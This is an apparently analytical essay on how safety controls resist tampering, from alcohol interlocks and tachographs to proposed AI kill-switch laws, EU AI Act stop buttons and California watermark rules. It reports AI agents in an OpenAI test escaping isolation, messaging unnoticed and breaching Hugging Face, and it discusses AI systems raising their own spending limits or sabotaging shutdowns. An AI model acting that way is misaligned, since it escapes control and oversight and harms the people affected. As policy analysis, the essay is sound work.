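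NHTSA was supposed to finish the rule by November 2024. It published a long list of questions in January 2024 but had not proposed a standard by early 2026. One of its main concerns was accuracy. If the system wrongly stopped a sober driver on one trip in a thousand, someone who makes two trips a day would be stranded about once every 16 months. With 100 million such drivers, there would be 200,000 false stops a day.

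Opponents call the technology a "kill switch" and fear that the government could use it to stop or track cars. The law requires neither a remote connection nor police access, but it sets no rules for what manufacturers may do with the data. In January 2026 Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, tried to block funding for the requirement, and the House rejected his amendment by 268 votes to 164. Congress has so far kept the mandate in law, but it hasn't yet faced complaints from drivers whose cars won't start.

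### Interlocks for people who have driven drunk

Courts and licensing authorities have long required people convicted of drunk driving to use a simpler device, the alcohol interlock. The driver has to blow into it before the car will start, and again at intervals during the trip. The interlock records the results, and a service centre reads them every month or two.

These devices work well while they are fitted. Elder and colleagues reviewed 15 studies in 2011. The median result was a rearrest rate for drunk driving about 67% lower among drivers with an interlock than among comparison groups, most of whom had lost their licences. After the devices were removed, the rates became similar again.

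Most of these studies didn't assign drivers at random, and drivers who agree to an interlock may be more careful anyway. A Maryland trial published by Rauch and colleagues in 2011 avoided this problem by randomly assigning nearly 2,000 drivers with several alcohol offences to either a two-year interlock programme or the usual treatment. The interlock group's risk of another offence was 36% lower during the programme and 26% lower in the two years after it. The effect during the programme was smaller than in the earlier studies partly because some drivers assigned to it didn't have a device installed. The lower risk afterwards suggests that some drivers changed their habits, contrary to the earlier studies, but this is only one trial.

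A driver can avoid the interlock by borrowing another car, so the device doesn't provide complete mediation. Drivers can also refuse to install it, and in many places only a minority of eligible offenders have had one fitted.

Yet the belt interlock lasted little more than a year, while this one has survived for decades. It affects a small group of convicted people, many of whom could not otherwise drive. They therefore have a reason to accept the device, and voters have little sympathy for those who complain.

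### The silenced whistle at Chase

Sixteen people died on 4 January 1987 when three linked Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal near Chase, Maryland, and into the path of an Amtrak passenger train travelling at over 100 miles an hour.

The Conrail cab had a whistle meant to sound when the signals ahead became more restrictive, but somebody had muffled it. The crew had also been smoking marijuana and had not done the required equipment test before leaving. An alarm that sounds many times a day is a nuisance, and a crew that always watches the signals may feel it does not need one. The number of other crews that had silenced theirs is unknown, because such alarms attract attention only when something goes wrong.

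Congress responded with the Rail Safety Improvement Act of 1988, which made it illegal to tamper with safety devices on trains and let the government punish individual employees as well as railway companies. Under the rules that followed, someone who knowingly drives a train with a disabled device can be penalised even if a colleague disabled it. This gives the next driver a reason to check the cab and report problems, which helps because a railway company can't put an inspector in every locomotive.

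The muffled whistle could only warn the crew. Nothing would have stopped the locomotives if the crew ignored it, so the act also required trains on that line to have automatic controls that apply the brakes if the driver doesn't respond to a signal. A law against tampering with the whistle would have done much less on its own, because a tired driver can miss a working alarm.

### The spy in the cab

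European truck drivers must take a 45-minute break after four and a half hours of driving, and may normally drive no more than nine hours a day. A tachograph records when the truck moves and who is driving it. Both the driver and the haulage company can gain from falsifying the record, because another hour on the road may mean another delivery. British drivers called the tachograph the "spy in the cab", and Britain made it compulsory only after the European Court of Justice ruled against the government in 1979.

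The tachograph doesn't stop the truck. A driver who has been at the wheel for eleven hours can keep going, so the device is meant to be tamper-evident and not fail-closed. This avoids the false stops that ruined the seat-belt interlock, but it works only if somebody examines the records. EU law divides that job among several parties:

- **Seals.** The connections between the tachograph and the sensor on the gearbox are sealed, so anyone who interferes with them should leave a trace.
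- **Licensed workshops.** Only approved workshops may install, repair and calibrate the device, and they have to inspect it at least every two years. National authorities audit the workshops, partly without notice, and have to watch for conflicts of interest with hauliers.
- **Personal cards.** Drivers, companies, workshops and inspectors each have their own kind of card, which determines what they can do with the device.
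- **Checks.** Member states have to check at least 3% of drivers' working days, some at the roadside and some at the company's premises.

Each of these has been defeated at times. Workshops have taken bribes, and drivers have used other people's cards. The EU has therefore kept changing the tachograph. Since 2019, new trucks have had tachographs that also record satellite positions, which makes it harder to pass off a moving truck as parked. The new devices can also send a short radio message to roadside inspectors, who can then pick out suspicious trucks without stopping all the others. The law forbids automatic fines based on these messages, so an inspector has to stop the truck and check it first.

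Inspectors concentrate on suspicious trucks, so their results don't show how common tachograph tampering is overall, which makes it hard to say how well the system works. But tachographs have been compulsory for decades even though many drivers still dislike them, and European governments have tightened the checks more often than they have loosened them.

### Why some controls lasted

The most striking difference between tachographs and the emission controls on pickups is that tachographs are regularly inspected. A haulier knows that a workshop will check the truck within two years and that it may be stopped on the road at any time. Many owners of altered pickups never face a comparable check, so enforcement depends on finding the sellers of defeat devices, and in 2026 a single Justice Department memo removed the threat of prison for them. More than two dozen countries share responsibility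 for tachographs, so if one government loses interest, its neighbours can still stop that country's trucks.

A second condition is that people can do their work with the control in place. The set-up mode on a milling machine and the more gradual slowing of diesel trucks both remove a reason to defeat the control, and the estimates for light barriers suggest that this matters. But when a control is meant to prevent what the operator wants to do, as the tachograph is meant to prevent longer working days, only inspection and penalties are left.

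Penalties also seem to work better when they apply to others besides the person who defeats the control. After Chase, the next driver had a reason to report a disabled control. By contrast, German factories where managers tolerated tampering had more defeated guards and more accidents.

The seat-belt interlock roughly doubled belt use and had none of the technical problems that usually make a control fail, but Congress abolished it because too many ordinary people found it annoying. Any country that requires controls on AI systems should therefore treat its own legislature as one of the parties that could disable them, especially if the controls often stop people who have done nothing wrong. Experience with alcohol interlocks suggests applying controls first to a small group for which the need is obvious.

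These lessons come from a handful of cases, and only the alcohol interlock figures come from an experiment. Truck inspections may also have lasted because the trucking industry benefits from them, since hauliers that follow the rules don't want to lose business to those that cheat.

### How AI systems differ

An inspector can see a missing exhaust filter, and the German inspectors found many of the 202 defeated machines by looking, but nobody can tell by looking whether someone has trained away a language model's refusals. Remote attestation covers only declared computers. Defeat devices for diesel trucks are the closest parallel, because many are software. EPA learned of them mainly from the sellers' records.

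The sellers also had a reason to keep each copy tied to one truck. But somebody who removes the safeguards from an open-weight model can give it away to everyone, so there may be no sales records to subpoena and no way to estimate the number of copies. Half a million trucks had to be altered one at a time, while a model has to be altered only once before other people can download it.

Machines also change slowly. The current edition of ISO 14119 appeared 11 years after the previous one, and a milling machine from that period is probably still running with the same door. An AI company may replace its model several times a year and change the tools connected to it even more often. An inspection every two years, as in a workshop, would be of little use for the purchasing agent, which could have a new model and three new payment tools by the following month.

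The largest difference is that an AI agent may look for a way around a check on its own, and it can try many routes while the operator is asleep. A milling machine does not try to defeat its own guard. A person has to spend 12 minutes doing it, and that person knows roughly how and can be trained, dismissed or fined. Even Volkswagen's software cheated only because engineers had written it to do so. ISO 14119's advice to remove the motive still applies to AI, since an agent with a permitted way to buy an urgent pump has less reason to look for another one. But no one can learn an agent's motives by interviewing it, as the German inspectors did with machine operators, and a fine does not deter it, so the penalties have to fall on the people who build and run it.

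## Laws that require AI systems to be stoppable

In the summer of 2026, politicians in Washington and London proposed laws to ensure that someone can stop a powerful AI system. The European Union had already passed such rules but has postponed many of them.

The term "kill switch" is used for several different things a law can do. To make sure it could stop the model behind the workshop's purchasing agent, a government could require the company that hosts the model to have a working off switch. It could authorize an official to order the company to use the switch. It could also require the company to protect the switch, so that neither an administrator nor the model can quietly disconnect it. A law can do any one of these without the others, so an official may have the power to order a shutdown that nobody can carry out, or a company may have a switch on paper that an engineer has since disconnected.

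### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill in the US House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 that combines a required switch with a power to order its use. Lieu's office published the text of the bill, U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), in a draft dated ten days earlier, so some details may have changed before it became H.R. 9917. The draft covers a company that meets all of these conditions:

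- It operates an AI system that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop, or a product that incorporates such a system.
- It offers the system to others through a hosted service, a programming interface or something similar.
- It and its affiliates earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

The bill would therefore cover the largest model providers but not the workshop. It probably wouldn't cover a developer that only publishes weights for others to download, and no switch could reach those copies anyway. The Secretary of Homeland Security, acting through the head of the cybersecurity agency CISA, would have to update the definitions every year.

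Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to issue a rule requiring these companies to maintain the technical capability to:

1. stop the system's inference, the computation that produces its answers;
2. cut off users' access;
3. suspend particular accounts, users or patterns of use that the company or the Secretary has identified as a risk;
4. shut the system down.

In writing the rule, the Secretary would also have to consider, but not necessarily adopt, milder measures, such as slowing the system down, disabling one of its abilities, or moving the services that depend on it to a backup or an earlier version. The purchasing agent, for example, could lose the ability to make payments but still be able to compare offers. CISA would have 180 days to publish voluntary standards for shutting systems down, so companies might have to build their switches three months before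 the government describes a good one.

The Secretary could order a company to act once a "covered incident" has occurred, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users where practicable and confirm that it has complied. The government would then have to verify this, for example by inspecting the site. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force while the Secretary decided. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would count as denied. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The order would have no expiry date.

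Some covered incidents are disasters, such as unintended conduct by the AI that kills at least ten people or causes $100 million in damage. But the definition also includes a "loss-of-control scenario", which requires no harm. One example is an AI system that changes its operating rules or safety restrictions without permission. If the purchasing agent raised its own limit from 5,000 to 9,000 euros to buy a pump, that would seem to qualify, and the government could in principle order measures against a model with millions of other users. Only the requirement that measures be proportionate would prevent an overreaction.

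The maximum penalty is $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the provisions on emergency orders. A company with the minimum revenue of $500 million a year takes in about $1.4 million a day, so even the lower penalty would exceed its revenue. A company with revenue of $50 billion a year takes in about $137 million a day and could pay the higher penalty with about a seventh of that, though the government could also ask a court to make it comply.

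### How hard would the switch be to disable?

The bill doesn't set a level of tamper resistance, specify who must be unable to disable the switch, or require companies to test the switch before an emergency. A script that any administrator could delete might satisfy the wording. CISA could require more in its rule, but the bill doesn't oblige it to.

Under the bill, sabotage of a shutdown or interference with one by the AI is a covered incident, which the company must report within 15 days of becoming aware of it. But people may not discover the problem until they try to use the switch. The company also avoids a penalty for a technical defect if it corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A switch that fails in an emergency has a technical defect, so a company that neglected its switch might escape a penalty by repairing it after the emergency.

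The lack of a standard matters somewhat less here than it would for the spending limit, because a developer usually wants to be able to stop its own model, while the company with the purchasing agent may want to remove its limit. The greater danger is probably that developers will neglect the stop mechanism, which regular drills would reveal.

### The Hugging Face breach as a test case

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company whose platform hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing their hacking abilities. PYMNTS's *House Bill Seeks DHS Authority to Throttle Rogue AI Systems* reports that the incident involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable model that OpenAI had not yet released. Mondaq's *Digital Explainer* reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged 70,000 messages and files over several days, and that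 about 700 of them carried out the attack.

Ted Lieu's office says the breach is one of two incidents the bill would address (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026), but it is doubtful that the bill would have applied to the breach.

OpenAI would almost certainly be a covered company because of the models it sells. It is less clear whether the bill would apply to its unreleased model, since the bill defines covered companies by the systems they offer to others and the revenue from those systems. Arguably, a company covered because of one model needs a switch for all its expensive models, but the text doesn't settle this. A developer that kept its only powerful model for internal use would not be covered.

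A bigger obstacle is that the bill excludes anything that happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing". The bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, so the government could argue that the environment was no longer controlled once the agents were inside another company's systems. OpenAI could reply that the whole episode was part of a structured test, a term the bill doesn't define. The breach killed nobody and doesn't appear to have caused $100 million in damage, but this makes little difference because the exclusion applies to every kind of covered incident.

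Some exclusion is justified because researchers deliberately put models in situations where they might resist a shutdown. If every such result counted as an incident, companies would have a reason to test less. The drafters could avoid discouraging tests while excluding only events that stay inside the test environment.

Even without the exclusion, an emergency order would probably have come too late. Hugging Face reported the breach about a week before OpenAI announced, on 21 July, that its models had caused it. Until then, the government would have had no obvious company to send an order to. OpenAI could presumably have stopped its own test at any time, but the agents' messages had gone unnoticed for days, so an alarm would have helped more than another way to shut the test down.

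### The case for the bill, and its problems

Lieu argues that AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions, such as carrying out financial transactions, and that the government needs clear authority to shut down a system that goes wrong. His office cites a poll by the AI Policy Institute in which 86% of voters supported a guaranteed shutdown capability. The short-lived seat-belt interlock suggests that such support may fade after the first shutdown of a service that people use every day.

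Mark Beall of The AI Policy Network, which supports the bill, compares shutdown controls to the brakes that allow cars to go fast. He expects developers with good controls to win customers that their competitors can't. If he is right, many developers would build these controls without a law, and the law would matter mainly for those that skimp on safety.

Companies that depend on a model have the most obvious reason to worry about a shutdown. TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that the bill raises concerns about business continuity. The workshop could order its pump by telephone, but a hospital that schedules its operating theatres with the same model might have no one left who can do it by hand. Switching to an earlier version of the model would help only if that version didn't share the fault. Someone unauthorized could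 also gain control of the switch.

Developers may not be able to build the switch for every customer. The bill contains no exemption for government customers, so the rule might cover Claude Gov, which Anthropic can't shut down. Anthropic would then need a switch inside the military's own systems, which the Pentagon is unlikely to accept.

On 26 November 2026 the bill was still in committee. Bills that Congress hasn't passed lapse when a new Congress meets in January, so Lieu and Moran would have to introduce theirs again. They may find more support then, because Democrats will control both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) also reports that Moran is co-chairing a new House caucus on AI safety with more than two dozen members.

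### Suspension under the FRONTIER Act

A second bill, introduced on the same day, would let the government act before anything goes wrong. U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), or H.R. 9925, is mainly about audits and incident reports, but Section 8 would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Lori Trahan's office, a catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that the model will contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as a cyberattack the model carries out without meaningful human oversight.

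The FRONTIER Act would fit the Hugging Face breach better in one respect, because it covers models that a developer uses only internally. But Commerce would have had to show that the agents posed a threat of far more damage than they caused.

The suspension would start with a provisional order, which Commerce could issue on a preliminary judgement. The developer would first get a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. The developer could also demand a hearing, at which Commerce would have to justify the order. The provisional order would lapse after 45 days at most. A final order would last 90 days, and Commerce could renew it only with a new finding based on the facts at that time. Courts could not review a provisional order until Commerce issued a final one, except on constitutional grounds.

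An order would also apply to modified copies of the model and, unless it exempted them, to new models trained in substantial part on the suspended model's outputs. Without this rule, a developer could suspend a model and then release a lightly retrained copy under another name. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and a person who wilfully violated an order could go to prison for up to ten years.

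The FRONTIER Act's suspension power doesn't come with a list of technical capabilities like the one in the Kill Switch Act, so a developer that had lost control of its model could receive a lawful order and be unable to obey it. The bills would therefore complement each other, but they would need some reconciling. The FRONTIER Act would make its procedure the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The Kill Switch Act would give the Secretary of Homeland Security a separate power that could cover some of the same emergencies.

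The FRONTIER Act started with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, was reworking the bill in November and might go ahead without her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte.

### Eighteen days without Fable and Mythos

The US government had already stopped two AI models in June 2026 without a law written for the purpose. On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals. The order was based on export controls, which can also cover giving controlled technology to foreigners inside the United States, so it applied to foreign nationals both abroad and in the country, including Anthropic's own employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping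 US Order* (2026) calls the order unprecedented and reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent it.

Anthropic switched both models off for everyone that evening. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said this was the only way to ensure compliance. The order was aimed at foreigners, but a provider that doesn't know its customers' nationality can't exclude only the foreign ones. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised AI companies to consider whether they need controls that check nationality. The Kill Switch Act's requirement that companies be able to suspend particular accounts would help only if the companies also collected that information.

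The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards. The company said that the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would halt nearly all new releases. Anthropic had an interest in playing the problem down, but the government published no finding, so outsiders couldn't judge who was right.

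Commerce lifted the restriction on 30 June. The department's letter, quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), says that exporting the models no longer requires a licence. Under the FRONTIER Act, the government would have had to give at least a preliminary basis for such an order and offer a hearing. But the act's exclusive procedure applies only to orders based on an imminent catastrophic risk, so an official citing another reason, such as foreign espionage, might still be able to use export controls.

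The episode shows that a willing developer can switch off a hosted model within hours. If the workshop's agent had been running on Fable 5, it would have stopped over a weekend without notice because of a dispute between an American company and its government. The workshop could have moved the agent to one of Anthropic's older models, which the order didn't affect, if someone had already checked that the agent worked with it.

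### Britain's last-resort powers

Four days after the order, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science and technology committee, cited it as evidence that a foreign government's decision could disrupt British services. She was speaking in a debate on a bill to update Britain's cybersecurity rules. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) reproduces part of the debate.

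Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed "last-resort powers" that would let a minister order the shutdown of a data centre, or of AI systems running in one, during an emergency. Eleven other MPs, including two Conservatives, backed his proposal, UK Parliament's *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026). The Commons did not add it to the bill. The Liberal Democrat peer Tim Clement-Jones proposed a revised version in the House of Lords, and its text is in UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

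To order a shutdown, the minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that an AI system had contributed to a security or operational failure in important computer systems, and that this posed a catastrophic risk, for example to essential services or human life. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days of the order. In some circumstances, the affected company could ask the High Court for relief, including compensation.

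Clement-Jones's version would require more preparation for a shutdown than either American bill. Data centres and AI providers would have to install the necessary equipment, set up a secure channel for receiving the minister's order and hold regular emergency exercises. Before restarting, they would have to report on what went wrong and take steps to prevent a repeat. Failing to meet these requirements would be a crime punishable by up to two years in prison. The exercises are particularly useful because a drill would probably reveal a disconnected switch. However, shutting down a whole data centre is a crude measure, since it may also cut off a school's website or a doctor's records hosted there.

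| Power | Who gives the order | What must have happened | Time limit on the order | Must the means exist in advance? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Secretary of Homeland Security | A covered incident | None stated | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Secretary of Commerce | A finding of imminent catastrophic risk; a preliminary one is enough at first | 45 days, then 90, renewable | No specific requirement |
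| Export controls (used in June 2026) | Commerce Department | A national security concern | None known; lifted after 18 days | No |
| British amendment (rejected by the government) | A minister | An AI-related failure that poses a catastrophic risk | None stated; a review must come before restarting | Yes, with exercises |

The British government rejected the idea in September. Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026), which relays a BBC report, gives the government's reason that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere. This argument is strong for a model that attacks British hospitals from servers in Texas, but much weaker for a faulty system that runs in a British data centre and controls part of the electricity grid, since stopping it there would end the problem. ITPro's *An AI kill switch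 ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security* quotes Clement-Jones as calling the powers a "vital safety net" and also reports the view that Britain needs to rely less on foreign technology.

In October the government proposed its own clauses. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that one is meant to help the government understand how AI-related security incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) describes a clause that would give the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Testing might reveal a dangerous model before an emergency, but enforcing the clause against a company in California would be much harder than passing it.

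### The stop button in the EU's AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, the person who stops the system usually works for the operator and doesn't need a government order. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and interrupt it with a "stop" button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

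High-risk uses include hiring, credit scoring and the operation of critical infrastructure. If an AI system that ranks job applicants starts rejecting everyone over 50, the employee overseeing it must be able to stop it. The operator must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Authority is as important as the stop button, because an employee who expects trouble for stopping the system may leave it running. Ordinary purchasing isn't listed as high-risk, so the workshop's agent wouldn't need a stop button under this article.

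Article 14 requires more than an off switch, because the system must stop in a safe state. The developer of a system that balances a power grid, for example, would have to work out in advance what should take over when it stops.

Article 15 comes closer to requiring that controls be hard to remove. High-risk systems must be resilient against attempts by "unauthorised third parties" to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. The protection has to suit the circumstances and the risks, but the article doesn't set a minimum level like those for security modules. It is also aimed at outsiders, so it probably doesn't cover an operator that disables the stop button on its own system. The act deals with operators mainly by making them liable. They have to use the system according to its instructions, and an operator that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on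 the developer's legal duties. A developer that breaks its duties for high-risk systems can be fined up to 15 million euros or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

These articles were due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that have their own EU safety rules, such as lifts. Until December 2027, a company that sells hiring software without a stop button doesn't violate Article 14.

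The act also lets the European Commission require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, such as the one behind the purchasing agent, if the model breaks the rules or poses a serious risk across the EU. Here too, the provider would be unable to control copies that people had already downloaded.

### Machines that must record tampering

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, deals more directly with people who interfere with a control. With some exceptions, a machine such as the workshop's milling machine must have an emergency stop that works in every operating mode. A section called "protection against corruption" covers the software that the machine's safety depends on.

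The manufacturer must identify that software and the associated data, and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show at any time which safety software is installed. It must also collect evidence of any intervention in the software, whether legitimate or not. If a technician changes the program so that the cutter keeps turning with the door open, the machine must record the change, even if the technician works for the owner. Because authorised overrides are recorded too, an investigator can compare the record with the work permits. The manufacturer must make it possible to keep the log of interventions and safety-software versions for five years, and the authorities can ask for it when they need to check that the machine complies.

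The regulation therefore requires the safety software to be tamper-evident, but it is vaguer about how tamper-resistant the software must be. "Adequately" could mean a password on one machine and a sealed controller on another, and technical standards will have to supply the details. The regulation applies to machines that manufacturers sell from January 2027 onwards, so older ones can stay in use without such a log. The log will deter few owners unless somebody reads it, and a workshop may go years without an inspection.

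The regulation doesn't cover the purchasing agent, which is software without a machine, but the Kill Switch Act could include a similar requirement. A company that already has to maintain a shutdown mechanism could also have to keep a protected record of every change to it. CISA could ask for the record before an emergency and might find that an engineer had disconnected the switch months earlier. Keeping the record would cost little compared with the mechanism itself.

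## Bans on removing controls, and the rights of owners, developers and users

A record of tampering deters people only if they have something to lose when somebody reads it. The law can provide that threat by letting a government fine anyone who removes a control or sells tools for removing it, as the Clean Air Act does for emission controls, though this doesn't make the control itself any stronger. Such a ban looks most useful where technical protections are weakest, especially for open-weight models, since anyone with a copy can train the safeguards away. But people can download a model without giving their names, and a government can't fine them if it can't identify them.

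### California's hidden mark

Suppose the workshop starts selling reconditioned pumps and uses an image model to make pictures for its catalogue. The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), passed as SB 942, requires the developer of such a model to put a hidden, computer-readable mark in the pictures. The mark records the developer, the system and its version, the time, and a unique identifier. The same duty applies to video and audio, but not to text. The Act's original wording required the mark to be "permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove", as far as this was technically feasible.

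Under the act, a developer that licensed its model to another company also had to require by contract that the licensee keep the marking function. If the developer learned that the licensee had disabled this function, it had to revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee then had to stop using the system. The California Legislature authorised the Attorney General and local government lawyers to seek a court order against a licensee that kept using it.

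The 96-hour revocation rule is no longer in force. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, moved the start of the act from January to 2 August 2026, as Mayer Brown's *New Obligations Under The California AI Transparency Act And Companion Chatbot Law* (2025) explains. On 30 September 2026 another amendment, SB 1000, replaced the rule with immediate effect, so it had applied for about two months. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) describes the new procedure:

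1. A developer that licenses its system tells the licensee about the act's requirements.
2. If the developer knows that an identifiable licensee has changed the system so that it no longer complies, the developer has 72 hours to end the licence or notify the licensee.
3. A licensee that receives this notice has 96 hours to repair the system or stop using it and offering it to others, including any copies and modified versions. It must also report what it did.
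4. If the licensee doesn't report, or reports that it did neither, the developer must inform the Attorney General.

The two deadlines add up to 168 hours, so the altered system could lawfully produce unmarked pictures for a week after the developer learns of the problem. SB 1000 doesn't require developers to look for violations. According to Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1000* (2026), the industry group TechNet had complained that an earlier version of the bill made developers police their customers. The final version reduces that burden, but it also gives developers a reason to avoid learning of violations, since the 72 hours start only once they know.

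Fines under the act are $5,000 per violation, and each day of a developer's violation counts separately. A developer that ignored the marking requirement for a year could owe about $1.8 million for a single continuing violation, which could ruin a small company but which a large one could afford.

### A legal standard that engineers can't yet meet

The law requires marks that are extraordinarily difficult to remove, but the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged in its analysis that ordinary software can strip watermarks relatively easily. People can also add a false mark to a genuine photograph so that viewers dismiss the photograph as artificial.

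Open-weight models make the problem worse because whoever runs the model controls the marking step. *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, an engineer's commentary on the August draft, points out that no embedded mark is hard to remove for someone who has the weights. The draft required marking only "to the extent it is technically feasible", and the final law keeps this qualification. Either the qualification excuses developers of open-weight models, or nobody can lawfully make such a model available in California. The first reading seems more likely, since the committee's analysis describes the qualification as a limit on the marking duty, but a developer who relies on that reading would have to pay the fine if it is wrong.

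This uncertainty now affects far more people. The act originally covered only systems with more than a million monthly users. SB 1000 removed that threshold (National Law Review, *California Enacts AI Spokespeople, Chatbots and Content Disclosures Laws*, 2026), so a student who publishes a modified image model could be covered.

From 1 January 2027, websites that offer models for download may not knowingly offer one that doesn't place the required marks. In the commentary, the engineer expects these websites to filter models automatically, block Californian visitors, or accept only models whose developers vouch for them. This rule may matter more for open models than the licensing procedure does, because authorities can locate a hosting company and collect penalties from it.

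### Finding the person who removed it

Suppose a stranger downloads an image model under a false name, disables the marking and passes the altered copy on. California's procedure for licensees doesn't help, because it applies only if the developer can identify the licensee. The Attorney General could act against a website that knowingly hosts the altered model, but the stranger can share it privately or use a site abroad.

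China has a more direct ban. Its measures on labelling AI-generated content took effect on 1 September 2025 and require both visible labels and hidden ones in a file's metadata, the descriptive data stored with its content. Nobody may maliciously delete, alter, forge or hide these labels, or supply tools or services for doing so. A provider may give a user content without the visible label if the user accepts responsibility for labelling it, but the provider must then keep a record for at least six months.

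The Chinese authorities have a better chance of finding someone who removes a label, because online services in China must check their users' real identities. The same checks also make it easier to find people who criticise the government. The ban can do little to stop someone outside China from altering a model on a home computer. The word "maliciously" is also open to dispute, for instance when an editor crops a label out of a picture to make the picture fit on a page.

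Developers can write a similar ban into a model's licence. Since version 3.2, the usage policy for Meta's Llama models has forbidden users to intentionally circumvent or remove safety measures. This gives Meta grounds to sue a company that sells an altered model under its own name. But only Meta can enforce the licence, and a developer gains little from suing a customer over harm to somebody else.

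The licence may also be hard to enforce. Copyright protects works with a human author, and a computer calculates a model's weights automatically, so it is unclear whether copyright covers them. In *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, the legal scholars Peter Henderson and Mark Lemley argue that many such terms may be unenforceable for this and other reasons. Without copyright, the licence is only a contract, which may not bind someone who got the weights from a friend and never agreed to it.

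Some licences don't try to stop users from removing controls. OpenAI published gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which allows anyone to modify the model and which OpenAI can't revoke. A coalition that included GitHub objected to SB 1000 partly because requiring developers to end licences doesn't work for irrevocable licences like this one. According to the engineer's commentary, the free-software advocate Bradley Kuhn replied that the dispute was moot because the systems in question weren't free software.

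### Section 1201

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998 is the broadest US ban on breaking digital locks. Congress wrote it mainly to stop people from copying films and music. But copyright also covers software, so manufacturers have invoked the section to protect locks on printers and tractors.

Section 1201 forbids bypassing a technical measure that controls access to a copyrighted work. It also forbids supplying tools made mainly to bypass either these measures or ones that prevent copying. Copyright owners and others harmed by a violation can sue, and a first offence committed wilfully and for profit can lead to up to five years in prison.

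This may not cover many AI controls. The 5,000-euro limit protects money, so an administrator who raises it doesn't gain access to a copyrighted work. Two appeals court rulings from 2004 also suggest that the law's reach is limited. In a case about garage-door openers, the Federal Circuit required a connection between the bypass and copyright infringement, though the Ninth Circuit, which covers California, rejected that requirement in 2010. In a case about Lexmark's printer cartridges, the Sixth Circuit held that a check didn't control access to the printer's software because anyone who bought the printer could read the software without passing the check.

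The Lexmark reasoning would make it harder for a developer to use section 1201 to protect the refusals in an open-weight model. The owner of a copy can already read all of the model's weights, so the refusals don't block access to it. A chip that won't run its own software without a valid licence is a better candidate for protection.

Congress built some exceptions into the law, and the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions for three years at a time. Since 2015 these exemptions have allowed owners to bypass locks to repair cars and tractors. Later rounds added household devices and medical equipment, and the 2024 round added commercial kitchen machines, including ice cream machines. The exemptions cover only the bypass and don't legalise the sale of tools, so a farmer may be allowed to unlock her tractor even though nobody is allowed to sell her the software she needs.

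### Testing a lock without breaking the law

Testing whether a control is hard to defeat requires trying to defeat it, so a ban on such attempts can keep people from discovering that a control is weak.

This happened with hidden marks long before AI-generated pictures. In September 2000 the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a music industry group, invited the public to try to remove its watermarks from sound recordings. The Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten and his colleagues removed several of them. They planned to present their findings in April 2001, but withdrew the paper after the industry warned them in a letter that they might be sued under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. They presented it that August, after going to court and after the industry had said it wouldn't sue, but other researchers might have given up.

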